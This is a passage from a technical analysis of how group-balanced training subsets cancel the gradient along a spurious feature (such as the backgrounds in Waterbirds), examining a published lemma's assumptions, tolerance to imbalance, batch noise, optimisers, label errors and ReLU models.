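Leave out the noise patch, as Deng and colleagues do in their update rules. Every aligned example then has the same output in favour of its label, $\gamma_c + \gamma_s$, and every conflicting example has $\gamma_c - \gamma_s$. Writing $\text{sigmoid}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the update at balance is

$$\Delta s_j = \tfrac{3}{2}\,\eta\,\beta_s^3\,\big[\text{sigmoid}(-\gamma_c-\gamma_s) - \text{sigmoid}(-\gamma_c+\gamma_s)\big]\, s_j^2.$$

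The sigmoid is an increasing function, so the bracket is zero only if $\gamma_s = 0$. It is negative when the spurious margin is positive and positive when the margin is negative. Some algebra turns it into

$$-\frac{\sinh \gamma_s}{\cosh\gamma_c + \cosh\gamma_s},$$

which is about $-\gamma_s/(1+\cosh\gamma_c)$ when $\gamma_s$ is small. All the spurious alignments move in the direction of the bracket's sign. Since $\gamma_s$ is $\beta_s^3$ times the sum of their cubes, it moves in the same direction, which is always towards zero. (The steps must be small enough not to overshoot.)

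Once the network relies a little on the background, the conflicting pictures have larger loss weights than the aligned ones. Because the two groups are equal in size, the conflicting pictures then contribute more to the gradient and reduce this reliance.

For example, take a core margin of 1 and a spurious margin of 0.5. The aligned examples have an output of 1.5 in favour of the label and a loss weight of 0.18. The conflicting examples have an output of 0.5 and a loss weight of 0.38. The difference between the weights is $0.18 - 0.38 = -0.20$, so the spurious margin shrinks when the groups are balanced. The published proof treats this difference as zero. If 95% of the training examples were aligned, the aligned examples would contribute $0.95 \times 0.18 \approx 0.17$ and the conflicting ones $0.05 \times 0.38 \approx 0.02$, so the spurious margin would continue to grow.

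This repairs and extends the lemma. The gradient is exactly zero whenever the spurious margin is zero, at any time in training and for any core margin. Otherwise, it reduces the spurious margin.

The same difference of loss weights appears in simpler and in more complicated models. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) analyses a linear classifier with one core weight and one spurious weight $w_s$, both starting at zero. For the exponential loss $e^{-y f}$ and very small steps, the solution in the notation used here is

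$$w_s(t) = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2\alpha t) - \ln(1+2(1-\alpha)t)\big].$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, the spurious weight reaches 1.15 at $t = 10$ and approaches 1.47. When $\alpha = 1/2$, the two logarithms are equal, so the spurious weight stays at exactly zero throughout training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the corresponding resting point for an idealised neuron trained on the logistic loss. If the core feature contributes nothing, the spurious margin settles at $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, or 2.94 for an aligned share of 95%. This is twice the limit in the linear model because the losses differ. Under the exponential loss, the core output multiplies every example's weight by the same factor, so it does not affect where the spurious output settles. Under the logistic loss, the resting point falls from the full logarithm towards half of it as the core margin grows. When the groups are balanced,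 the logarithm is zero and so is half of it, so the resting point is zero however strong the core feature is.

### When the core features differ between the two sets

So far, every example has had an equally strong core feature. Real aligned and conflicting pictures may differ in how easy the bird is to recognise. Let the core margin be $\gamma_c$ on the aligned examples and $\gamma_c'$ on the conflicting ones. The two loss weights are then equal when $\gamma_c + \gamma_s = \gamma_c' - \gamma_s$, which gives

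$$\gamma_s = \tfrac12(\gamma_c' - \gamma_c).$$

If the core margin is 2 on the aligned examples and 1 on the conflicting ones, the spurious margin settles at $-0.5$, and the output in favour of the label is 1.5 on both. The network then treats a water background as mild evidence for a landbird. Training on equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples therefore pushes the network towards equal confidence on the two sets. This leads it to ignore the background only if the birds are equally recognisable in both.

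The linear analysis avoids this difficulty by assuming that the core features have the same distribution among aligned and conflicting examples. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes a way to meet this assumption exactly in an experiment. The dataset contains two copies of each image, one with an aligned spurious feature and one with a conflicting one, so both groups have the same core features. A second dataset repeats the aligned copies until aligned images outnumber conflicting ones ten to one. On handwritten digits with an added channel whose pixels were all on or all off, a fully connected network trained on the second dataset was more vulnerable to changes in that channel at test time than one trained on the first. The comparison isolates the effect of the proportions, because the distinct images are the same in both datasets.

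In a group-balanced subset of photographs, the waterbirds on land are not the same birds in the same poses as the waterbirds on water. If the backgrounds are unrelated to how recognisable the birds are, the two sets differ only by chance. But if, for example, dark birds are harder to see against a forest than against a lake, the difference is systematic, and sampling more pictures would not remove it.

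*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) examines how such differences affect the speed of learning. It solves the training dynamics of a linear classifier on data from two subpopulations, each a cloud of points with its own size, spread and labelling rule. The classifier minimises squared error, so the remaining error on an example serves as its loss weight. A strong imbalance between a subpopulation's labels influenced the classifier first, then the magnitude of its inputs, and finally its share of the data. In one case, the classifier initially learned the subpopulation with the larger spread faster, although it had fewer examples, and the order later reversed.

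If the subpopulations are pictures with water and pictures with land, group balancing gives them equal shares of the data and the same mix of labels. It does not equalise the magnitude or spread of their inputs, so differences in either could still make the loss weights diverge during the warm-up.

### Small weights, noise and batches

Small initial weights keep the loss weights close to 1/2 at the start, but do not make them equal. For 40 neurons whose alignments have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a spurious feature of strength 1, the initial spurious margin has a standard deviation of about 0.024. If the core margin is negligible, a spurious margin of that size makes the average loss weights differ by 0.012. The corresponding factor on unbalanced data, $2\alpha-1$, is 0.9 at the aligned share of Waterbirds. The spurious margin depends on the cubes of the alignments, so it grows quickly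 with the size of the initial weights. A standard deviation of 0.3 gives a margin of about 0.66 and a difference of 0.32. This difference still acts to reduce the spurious margin, so with large weights the lemma's value of zero is wrong, but its practical implication is not reversed.

One can also make the initial output exactly zero by pairing the neurons and starting each pair with a random weight vector and its negative. The cubes of each pair cancel on every input, including the noise, so every loss weight starts at exactly 1/2. If the updates omit the noise patch, the spurious margin then stays at zero and the spurious alignments don't change, while the core alignments can still grow. This construction satisfies the lemma as stated. Setting all the weights to zero would not work because each update is proportional to the square of an alignment, so the network would learn nothing.

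Even when all loss weights are equal, the noise patch keeps the spurious gradient from being exactly zero, because the noise vectors overlap slightly with $v_s$. These overlaps average out less well in a smaller dataset, and a balanced subset of Deng and colleagues' synthetic data would contain only about 400 examples. With their noise level and dimension, though, the leftover gradient at the start of training is well under 1% of the spurious gradient that the full, unbalanced data produce for a typical neuron, which is too small to replace the missing correlation.

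The fifth premise, full-batch gradient descent, holds in the synthetic experiments but not in those on photographs and comments. For Waterbirds, Deng and colleagues used batches of 64. A random batch of 64 from the 224 balanced pictures contains 32 aligned ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4, so the aligned share of a typical batch lies between 45% and 55%. Too many aligned pictures in a batch push the network towards the background, and too few push it away. If each pass uses every picture once, a surplus in one batch means a deficit in the others, so the pushes approximately cancel over the pass. The spurious gradient is therefore close to zero on average rather than zero in every step.

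These experiments also started from pretrained networks instead of small random weights. A pretrained network's initial outputs and features depend on its earlier training, which the lemma does not cover.

### Zero output is not zero weight

In the linear model with a single spurious weight, the spurious output is zero only when that weight is zero. A network with many neurons can also reach zero by cancellation, because its spurious margin is proportional to $\sum_j s_j^3$, which can be zero even when every term is nonzero.

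For example, two neurons with spurious alignments 0.3 and $-0.2$ have a spurious margin of $0.027 - 0.008 = 0.019$ when $\beta_s = 1$, so training on balanced data lowers both alignments. This weakens the first neuron's response to the background but strengthens the second's, since its alignment was already negative. With very small steps, each alignment changes at a rate equal to its square times a factor shared by both neurons, so the reciprocals $1/s_j$ change by the same amount. They start at $1/0.3$ and $-1/0.2$ and reach equal and opposite values at $\pm 1/0.24$. The alignments are then 0.24 and $-0.24$, so their cubes cancel, the gradient is zero, and the alignments stop changing.

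By the same formula, no alignment can reach zero in finite time, because its reciprocal would have to become infinite. The alignments would all approach zero together only if they all had the same sign, which is very unlikely for 40 random neurons.

Often the spurious margin does not return all the way to zero. It shrinks at a rate proportional to the sum of the fourth powers of the alignments, which is tiny when the initial weights are small. The pull toward zero also fades once the network has learned the core feature, because all the loss weights then approach zero. In a rough estimate with 40 neurons and the feature strengths of the synthetic data ($\beta_c = 0.2$, $\beta_s = 1$), the spurious margin disappears almost completely before the network starts learning the core feature quickly if the initial alignments have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the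 margin shrinks by only about 1%. The margin is negligible in either case, but with the smaller standard deviation the spurious alignments are practically those of the untrained network.

The spurious alignment that remains after balanced training matters later because the growth of an alignment depends on its square. An alignment of exactly zero would stay at zero even on unbalanced data, apart from the effect of noise, but an alignment of 0.24 starts growing again as soon as the aligned examples outweigh the conflicting ones. In the example with two neurons, new aligned data would increase the positive alignment and shrink the negative one, so the cubes would no longer cancel and the network would begin to use the background.

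Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, does reduce the individual alignments. For Waterbirds, Deng and colleagues set both the learning rate and the weight decay to 0.01, so weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.9999 in a plain gradient step. Over the roughly 500 steps of the warm-up, this removes about 5% of an initial alignment. Some implementations of momentum make the effective step about ten times larger, which would raise the reduction to about 40%. Either way, more than half of the alignment would remain if nothing else changed it.

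Experiments on unbalanced data also suggest that a network can retain spurious features after it stops depending on them. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a moderately strong spurious correlation, the spurious weights grew and then shrank, and several of the ten neurons learned the core feature around step 500. Other neurons kept the spurious feature, even in runs where the network eventually classified both aligned and conflicting examples correctly. *Complexity Matters* reports the same split into two subnetworks and finds that networks retain the spurious feature even after fully learning the core one.

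Training on balanced data from the start can leave much less of the spurious feature in the network. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained convolutional networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, with red or blue noise across the top of each image as the spurious feature. They then tested whether a classifier could recover the colour from the network's last hidden layer. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time when the network had been trained on data in which colour and label were associated, and 48.6% of the time, no better than guessing, when it had been trained on balanced data. Balanced training also raised the network's worst-group accuracy, measured on images without the association, from 38.0% to 83.6%.

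This result is consistent with the two-neuron calculation. The networks in the simulations had first learned the spurious feature from unbalanced data, whereas little in the balanced digit data would have led those networks to learn it. The test also examined only the last hidden layer. Earlier layers may still respond to colour without passing the information on, and the weights left over from a small random initialisation may be too weak for a classifier to detect. The experiment shows that balanced training need not produce a usable representation of the spurious feature, but it does not show that all weights along that feature's direction have vanished.

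### Independent features are not equal groups

The first step of the argument requires only that there be as many aligned examples as conflicting ones, so that the average of $y\,a$ is zero. This differs from requiring the label and the spurious attribute to be statistically independent, which is how Schrouff and colleagues define a jointly balanced distribution. They reweight the groups to make the label and attribute independent while preserving the overall frequency of each, and mention equal group sizes as one way to implement this. Independence gives equal group sizes only if both labels are equally common and both attribute values are equally common.

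Suppose that 80% of the labels and 80% of the attributes are $+1$, and that the two are independent, so the attribute carries no information about the label. Both are positive in $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the examples and both are negative in 4%, so the aligned share is 68% and the average of $y\,a$ is 0.36. In the two-feature model, the spurious feature starts with a coefficient of $0.36 \times \tfrac32\beta_s^3$. If both features started with equal alignments, the spurious feature's alignment would start growing rapidly before the core feature's if the spurious feature were more than about 1.4 times as strong as the core feature.

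This uninformative feature still helps the network predict the more common label. Always predicting $+1$ would be right 80% of the time, but the network of Deng and colleagues has no bias term, a learned constant added to the output. Its neurons can't produce a constant either, because reversing the sign of every patch reverses the output. The spurious patch is positive in most examples, so the network can use it in place of a constant.

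A bias term changes the outcome once it has adapted to the label frequencies. The best constant output is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, which gives positively labeled examples a loss weight of 0.2 and negatively labeled examples a loss weight of 0.8. The table shows each group's contribution to the spurious gradient, which is the product of its share of the data, its loss weight, and $y\,a$.

| Group | Share of data | y·a | Contribution without a bias term | Contribution with a fitted bias term |
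|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = +1, a = +1 | 64% | +1 | +0.320 | +0.128 |
| y = +1, a = −1 | 16% | −1 | −0.080 | −0.032 |
| y = −1, a = +1 | 16% | −1 | −0.080 | −0.128 |
| y = −1, a = −1 | 4% | +1 | +0.020 | +0.032 |
| Sum | 100% | | +0.180 | 0 |

The cancellation in the last column happens only if the bias term is fitted first. If the bias starts at zero, the network begins with the loss weights in the second-to-last column, and the bias and the spurious feature grow together. With four equal groups, each group contributes +0.125 or −0.125 to the spurious gradient from the first step, and these contributions sum to zero with or without a bias term.

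Balancing the labels and the attributes separately is not enough either. In one case that Jain and colleagues analyse, two equally large subpopulations have opposite label imbalances. Positive and negative labels are equally common overall, but an example's subpopulation still predicts its label correctly in 90% of cases. The classifier aligned first with the direction that separates the subpopulations and only later with the true labelling rule. At the parameters they used, the first alignment is about 160 times faster than the second.

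Conversely, the label and the attribute can be associated even when the aligned share is one half. If the two aligned groups make up 45% and 5% of the data and the two conflicting groups 25% each, the average of $y\,a$ is zero, and so is the first gradient along the spurious feature. But the attribute is positive in 64% of examples with a positive label and 83% of those with a negative one. Once a bias term adapts to the more common label, the loss weights change and the gradient along the spurious feature is no longer zero.

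Equal groups exclude all these cases at once. For any dataset with two labels and two attribute values, the share of group $(y, a)$ is

$$\tfrac14\big(1 + y\,m_y + a\,m_a + y\,a\,m_{ya}\big),$$

where $m_y$, $m_a$ and $m_{ya}$ are the averages of the label, the attribute and their product over the whole dataset. The four shares are equal exactly when all three averages are zero. The cancellation in Lemma 3.1 uses only $m_{ya} = 0$; the other two equalities keep a bias term from disturbing it.

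## How exact the balance must be

The two halves of a warm-up subset are rarely exactly equal in practice. Some recorded backgrounds are wrong, and a random batch usually contains slightly too many or too few aligned pictures. The strength condition gives a first estimate of how much imbalance the network can tolerate. If both features start with equal alignments, the core feature takes off first as long as $\beta_c^3 > \beta_s^3(2\alpha-1)$. Solving for the aligned share gives

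$$\alpha < \tfrac12\left[1 + \left(\frac{\beta_c}{\beta_s}\right)^3\right].$$

The condition requires the imbalance, $2\alpha-1$, to be smaller than the core signal, given by the cubed strength ratio $(\beta_c/\beta_s)^3$. In the synthetic data of Deng and colleagues, $\beta_c = 0.2$ and $\beta_s = 1$, so the core signal is only 0.008 and the aligned share $\alpha$ must stay below 0.504. With $\beta_c = 0.8$, the core signal is 0.512 and the aligned share may reach about 0.756.

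The table gives these limits for four strength ratios and converts them into numbers of images for a subset the size of the one in Waterbirds. The last column uses squares instead of cubes, as in the two-layer network that Yang and colleagues analysed. All the values are calculated from the two conditions.

| β_c/β_s | Limit on α (cubes) | Most aligned pictures out of 224 | Limit on α (squares) |
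|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.504 | 112 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 125 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.756 | 169 | 0.820 |
| 0.9 | 0.865 | 193 | 0.905 |

In the first row, the cubic network tolerates no surplus. If one aligned picture has its background recorded wrongly and replaces a conflicting one, the split becomes 113 to 111. The imbalance is then 0.009, which is above the core signal.

### Small excesses have small effects

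The limit determines which feature grows faster early in training, but crossing it slightly does little damage. While the core feature contributes nothing, the spurious margin settles at $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the aligned share. This is only 0.04 at $\alpha = 0.51$. The core feature's growth rate is then multiplied by $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is almost 1 at $\alpha = 0.51$, 0.75 at $\alpha = 0.75$ and 0.19 at $\alpha = 0.95$. The core feature therefore takes about a third longer to start growing rapidly at $\alpha = 0.75$ than at exact balance, and about five times as long at $\alpha = 0.95$. Once the core margin exceeds the spurious margin, the network classifies the conflicting examples correctly, apart from the effect of noise.

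This calculation predicts that accuracy falls gradually as the groups become less equal. Results from Fazla and Hashemi can be used to check this. One of their baselines uses the true group labels to build a subset from every conflicting example plus randomly chosen aligned ones. They trained networks on subsets of several sizes, giving both classes equal total weight and keeping the number of training steps about the same. They used Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, in which the task is to tell urban cars from country cars and the background is the spurious feature. The aligned shares and resting margins in the table are calculated from their group counts.

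| Data kept | Aligned share | Resting spurious margin | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0 | 92.7% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 75% | 1.1 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| 40% | 87.5% | 1.9 | 86.6% | 76.3% |
| 60% | 91.7% | 2.4 | 83.5% | 72.8% |
| 80% | 93.7% | 2.7 | 81.5% | 70.3% |
| 100% | 95% | 2.9 | 81.2% | 66.0% |

Accuracy falls steadily on both datasets, with no sudden drop at any particular share. The larger subsets contain all the conflicting examples in the smaller ones plus more aligned ones, so a shortage of data cannot explain the decline. However, these networks were pretrained on other photographs and may have started with useful bird and car features. A network that starts from small random weights might be more sensitive to imbalance.

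Even a margin of 0.04 corresponds to a spurious alignment of 0.34 if one neuron accounts for the whole margin and $\beta_s = 1$. The spurious feature then enters the expansion stage with a larger head start than one would expect from the margin alone.

### Fluctuation from batch to batch

Even a perfectly balanced subset produces unbalanced batches. In a random batch of 64 from the Waterbirds subset, the imbalance is typically about 0.11 in one direction or the other. If birds were as weak relative to backgrounds as the core feature is relative to the spurious feature in the synthetic data, the imbalance would be 13 times the core signal of 0.008. In a single training step, the spurious alignment could easily change more than the core alignment.

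The core feature still gains the advantage over many steps, because every batch pushes it in the same direction while the imbalance changes sign. Even when each pass uses every picture once, the imbalances do not cancel exactly, because 224 pictures make three batches of 64 and one of 32. Each step averages over its batch, so a picture in the small batch counts twice as much as one in a full batch. Summed over the four steps of a pass, the remaining imbalance is typically 0.08, compared with a core signal of 0.03.

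The remainder has a random sign in each pass, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of passes. The core signal's total grows in proportion to the number of passes and overtakes the remainder's after about seven. After the 140 passes that Deng and colleagues used for Waterbirds, the core signal would total about 4.5 and the remainder about 1. If the core feature began to grow rapidly at that point, a typical spurious alignment would have changed by only 20% to 30%. If each batch were drawn independently, so that a pass could miss some pictures, the remainder would total about 3.

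Averaging works only if each step is small. Each update depends on the square of the current alignment, so a surplus in one batch and a deficit in a later one cancel only if the alignment barely changes in between. Averaging also requires many batches before the core feature starts growing rapidly. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps until then and reduces the total effect of the random imbalances, relative to the core signal, by about 30%.

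Sampling equally from each group within each batch prevents the problem. A batch of 64 would contain 16 pictures from each group, so the two sides would have equal numbers in every step. This has no drawback on the balanced subset, since every picture still appears equally often.

Drawing batches with equal numbers from each group out of the full training set has a different effect. In 75 batches, roughly one pass over Waterbirds, the network would see each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 21 times but at most a third of the landbirds on land. Deng and colleagues argue that a fast-learning network then soon fits the small groups, while unseen pictures from the large groups contribute most of the later gradients. In terms of the cancellation argument, the groups then have unequal loss weights even though each batch contains equal numbers from them.

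They tested this with GroupDRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% with a learning rate of 0.00001 and strong weight decay, but 77.3% with the faster settings they used for PDE. Weight decay differed as well as speed, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't show that speed alone caused the difference.

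### Optimisers that rescale gradients

The tolerance so far assumes that a small gradient produces a small step. Adam, one of the most common optimisers, breaks this link. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, point out that Adam's first step therefore depends only on the sign of the gradient. A residual of 0.001 moves a weight as far as a gradient of 1 would. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so this stops being true for extremely small gradients.)

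If one weight responds only to the core feature and another only to the spurious one, an imbalance of 0.001 is harmless under plain gradient descent because the core signal is eight times larger. Under Adam, both weights initially move at the same speed despite this difference. But on unbalanced data, Adam also removes the disadvantage that a weak core feature has under plain gradient descent, where the spurious gradient is much larger.

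Adam's rescaling has less effect on the residual when batches fluctuate. If the average imbalance is 0.01 but single batches vary by 0.11, the fluctuations dominate Adam's denominator, and the average step is only about a tenth of the full size. Rescaling also does not change where the average gradient is zero. With small steps, Adam can bring the spurious margin to its resting value sooner, but that value is still only 0.04 for an aligned share of 0.51. These calculations are only a guide, because most weights in real networks respond to both features, so Adam cannot rescale the two separately.

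Experiments on unbalanced data have given mixed results. Vasudeva and colleagues compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on random batches. In one test, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD. After they retrained only the last layer on balanced data, it rose to 84.7% with Adam and 71.0% with SGD, so the network trained with Adam had learned more about the vehicles. Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

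*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that Adam can also do worse than SGD when spurious features are present. In its experiments with digits and a spurious pixel, SGD did better when the pixel was faint. As the pixel became brighter, it harmed SGD more than it harmed Adam or Muon, another optimiser that rescales updates. One would expect this pattern if Adam amplifies weak spurious signals but reduces the advantage of strong ones.

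*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) had earlier tested a case closer to a small residual imbalance. It placed a spurious pattern in only three or ten training examples and found networks trained with Adam slightly more susceptible to it than those trained with SGD. All three comparisons concern training on data with a spurious correlation, so none of them directly tests a balanced warm-up. How Adam compares with SGD matters most for text datasets such as CivilComments, because Adam is standard for language and SGD for images, according to Vasudeva and colleagues.

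### Errors in the group labels

Batch imbalance changes direction from one batch to the next, but errors in the recorded backgrounds consistently skew the subset toward aligned pictures. Aligned pictures far outnumber conflicting ones, so even a low error rate puts many aligned pictures into the groups that should contain only conflicting ones.

Suppose each recorded background is wrong with probability $p$. Of the examples recorded as conflicting, the share that really are conflicting is

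$$\frac{(1-p)(1-\alpha)}{(1-p)(1-\alpha) + p\,\alpha}.$$

When 95% of pictures are aligned ($\alpha = 0.95$) and 5% of group labels are wrong ($p = 0.05$), exactly half of the pictures recorded as conflicting are actually aligned. In Waterbirds, about 228 of the 240 conflicting pictures would keep their correct label, and about 228 aligned pictures would be mislabeled as conflicting. A balanced subset draws half its pictures from this mixed group and half from those recorded as aligned, nearly all of which are aligned. The subset is therefore about 75% aligned instead of 50%. With 1% errors, it is about 58% aligned.

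These values agree with a formula that Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) derived in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. For the limits above, the formula allows a label error rate of about 5% when the core feature is 0.8 times as strong as the spurious one. At 0.2 times the strength, it allows only about 0.04%, or two pictures in the Waterbirds training set. However, a subset with some wrong labels is still much better balanced than the data it came from. The resting spurious margin is 0.3 when 58% of examples are aligned and 1.1 when 75% are, compared with 2.9 in the full data.

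Stromberg and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier with squared loss and unlimited data, worst-group accuracy similarly falls gradually as more attributes are wrong. When half are wrong, balancing does no better than ordinary training.

They also added errors to the recorded attributes, used these attributes to balance the data, and retrained the last layer of trained networks on the result. On CelebA, accuracy fell steeply, and with 10% errors balancing did worse than their method, which ignores the recorded attributes. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious feature, 5% errors already caused a large drop. Waterbirds was barely affected, but only because they retrained on half of the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water backgrounds. Random errors there relabel as many pictures from land to water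 as from water to land. The errors would not balance out this way in a subset of the training set.

Unlike wrong background labels, wrong bird labels still let the spurious gradient cancel if the groups are defined by the same recorded labels the network trains on. But each mislabelled picture lowers the core alignment as much as a correctly labelled one raises it. If 5% of all bird labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 175 landbirds on land would be labelled as waterbirds on land, outnumbering the 53 real ones. About a quarter of the balanced subset would then have wrong labels, which would halve the growth of the core feature.

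*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled examples, and introduces a harsher test with errors only in the small groups, at rates of up to 60%. The effect on a balanced subset would depend on which labels define the groups. At the 60% rate, groups based on the labels with errors would leave only about 22 waterbirds on land, but the subset would remain nearly clean. Groups based on a separate, correct record would bring the mislabelled pictures into the subset. It would then be 80% aligned by the labels used in training, and the core feature would grow at 40% of its normal rate.

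### Groups inferred from a trained network

When the data has no labels for the spurious attribute, one can try to infer the groups from how a network trained on the unbalanced data behaves. The inferred groups also contain errors, usually more than human labels would.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) starts from the idea that a network classifies aligned pictures by a shared rule but memorises conflicting ones individually, which makes its predictions on the conflicting ones more fragile. Kumar trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to convergence, blurred every training picture and flagged those whose predicted class changed. This flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the aligned groups are so large, only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures (36.6%) were conflicting.

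Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged pictures and retrained the network, sampling the four resulting groups equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups. The published flag rates imply that his sampling reduced the aligned share from 95% to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came while the groups were still far from balanced, which fits the gradual decline in Fazla and Hashemi's results. Kumar used one dataset and one random seed, and did not test other blur sizes.

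He considers false alarms fairly harmless, because giving extra weight to an aligned picture does little damage. But they affect the balance of the groups more than missed conflicting pictures do. The aligned share would still be about 74% if the method flagged every conflicting picture but kept its false alarms, and about 49% if it kept its misses but had no false alarms. The missed pictures hardly affect the balance because they are few among thousands of aligned ones.

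In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the average position of each class in a trained network's feature space and treat an example as conflicting if it lies closer to the other class's average. In their linear data model, this separates the groups correctly if $\beta_s^2(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c^2$, in the notation used here. The spurious feature grows faster in Yang and colleagues' network under the same condition. The method can therefore find the groups when the spurious feature is strong enough to dominate, but may fail when it is weaker, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

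They used the inferred groups to learn a transformation that suppresses the spurious feature, and then retrained the classifier. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 91.1%. They learned the transformation from the validation set, where the backgrounds are already balanced, so the result may overstate how well the method would work with only unbalanced data. Still, with randomly chosen examples instead of the inferred groups, accuracy rose only to 74.0%, so the groups did contribute to the gain.

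Fazla and Hashemi's method scores each example's background and bird separately. They first train a network for a tenth of the usual time, giving more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, so that it learns mainly the background. They then train a second network with the first one's predictions added to its output, so that it learns what the background does not explain. An example's average loss during the first stage measures how hard its background is to use, and its average loss during the second measures how hard the bird is to recognise. The method first selects examples with a high background score, most of which should be conflicting, then fills the remaining places with examples covering a range of bird scores.

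Ordinary training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. On UrbanCars-B, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.0% to 84.3%. Replacing the inferred groups with the true ones, but keeping the bird or car scores, raised accuracy by less than one further point on both datasets. The same replacement added about five points on a coloured-digit dataset, so errors in the inferred groups reduced accuracy more there.

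Kumar used the inferred groups to rebalance a full retraining run, and Li and colleagues used them to adjust a trained network. Fazla and Hashemi's subset most closely resembles a warm-up set, but they never went on to add the remaining data. PDE would still need true group labels for its validation set even if it used one of these methods for its first stage.

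## Networks and data for which balance is not enough

The cancellation argument relies on a network that cubes its response to each patch separately. Most networks in use have a different activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron also sums its responses to all parts of the input before the activation, so the core and spurious features can affect each other's gradients.

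### Parities

*Complexity Matters* studies ReLU networks on inputs of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is the product of $c$ particular entries and equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of $s$ other entries and agrees with the label in a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. The remaining entries are noise. Products of more entries are harder to learn.

A lemma in the paper compares the initial gradient on the entries of each feature with the gradient on a noise entry. For some of the neurons, and with unlimited data, the extra push is proportional to

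$$\big(\alpha-\tfrac12\big)\big(\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}\big) \;\text{ for a spurious entry}, \qquad \tfrac12\big(\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}\big) \;\text{ for a core entry.}$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the correlation between a product of $k$ entries and the majority function, which outputs the more common sign in the input. When the groups are balanced, the spurious entries get the same gradient as the noise entries. The gradient on the core entries does not depend on $\alpha$. Both results match the two-feature model.

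The tolerance for imbalance, however, depends on how much more complex the core feature is than the spurious one. The size of $\xi_k$ falls by a factor of about $\sqrt n$ with each extra entry, so the core push is larger only if $2\alpha-1$ is below order $n^{-(c-s)/2}$. This limit shrinks by a factor of about $n$ for every two entries added to the core feature. If the core feature is much more complex, even a nearly balanced subset may favour the spurious feature at the start.

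The lemma covers only the initial gradient, but the paper's experiments go beyond it. The time needed to learn the core feature barely changed with $\alpha$ up to a threshold, then rose sharply. As the network learned the core feature, the spurious feature faded from it when the aligned share was about 0.6 but persisted when the share was high.

### The XOR model

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a ReLU network through training on the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. The label is $+1$ if the first two entries of the input differ and $-1$ if they are equal, so $y = -x_1x_2$. The third entry $x_3$ is the spurious feature and equals $y$ with probability $\alpha$. The other $d-3$ entries are coin flips. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone gives any information about the label, but $x_3$ does, so the network can use the spurious feature without combining entries.

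The network has $p$ neurons and computes

$$f(x) = \frac1p\sum_{j=1}^p a_j \max(0,\, w_j\cdot x).$$

Training changes both the input weights $w_j$ and the output weights $a_j$, and draws a fresh batch of examples at every step. While the outputs are close to zero, a neuron's weight on $x_3$ changes on average by

$$\Delta w_3 = \eta\, a\,\big(\alpha - \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\big).$$

The asymmetry term $\varepsilon$ arises because a neuron learns only from inputs that activate it, and the first three entries jointly affect which inputs those are. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that $\varepsilon$ is negligible compared with a constant $\alpha-\tfrac12$. With balanced groups, however, only $\varepsilon$ remains, so its size and sign matter.

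Treating a neuron's response to the noise entries as normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a push on $w_3$ of about $0.4\,\eta\, a\, w_1w_2w_3/\sigma^3$ at balance. For random initial weights, this is smaller than the push on the core weights by a factor of about $d$, so with 100 entries it is about 1% of the core push. In a neuron that is learning the core feature, $a\,w_1w_2$ is negative, so the push helps by shrinking $w_3$. The same approximation gives a core push of about $0.4/\sqrt d$, in units where the spurious push is $\alpha-\tfrac12$. With 100 entries, the spurious push is therefore larger once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.54.

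On unbalanced data, LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. The spurious weight of each neuron takes the sign of its output weight, passing through zero if it started with the other sign.
- **Phase Ib** brings exponential growth of the spurious weights. The core weights also grow in proportion to their size, but from a contribution about $\sqrt d$ times smaller. At the end of the phase, the network's answer is almost always $x_3$.
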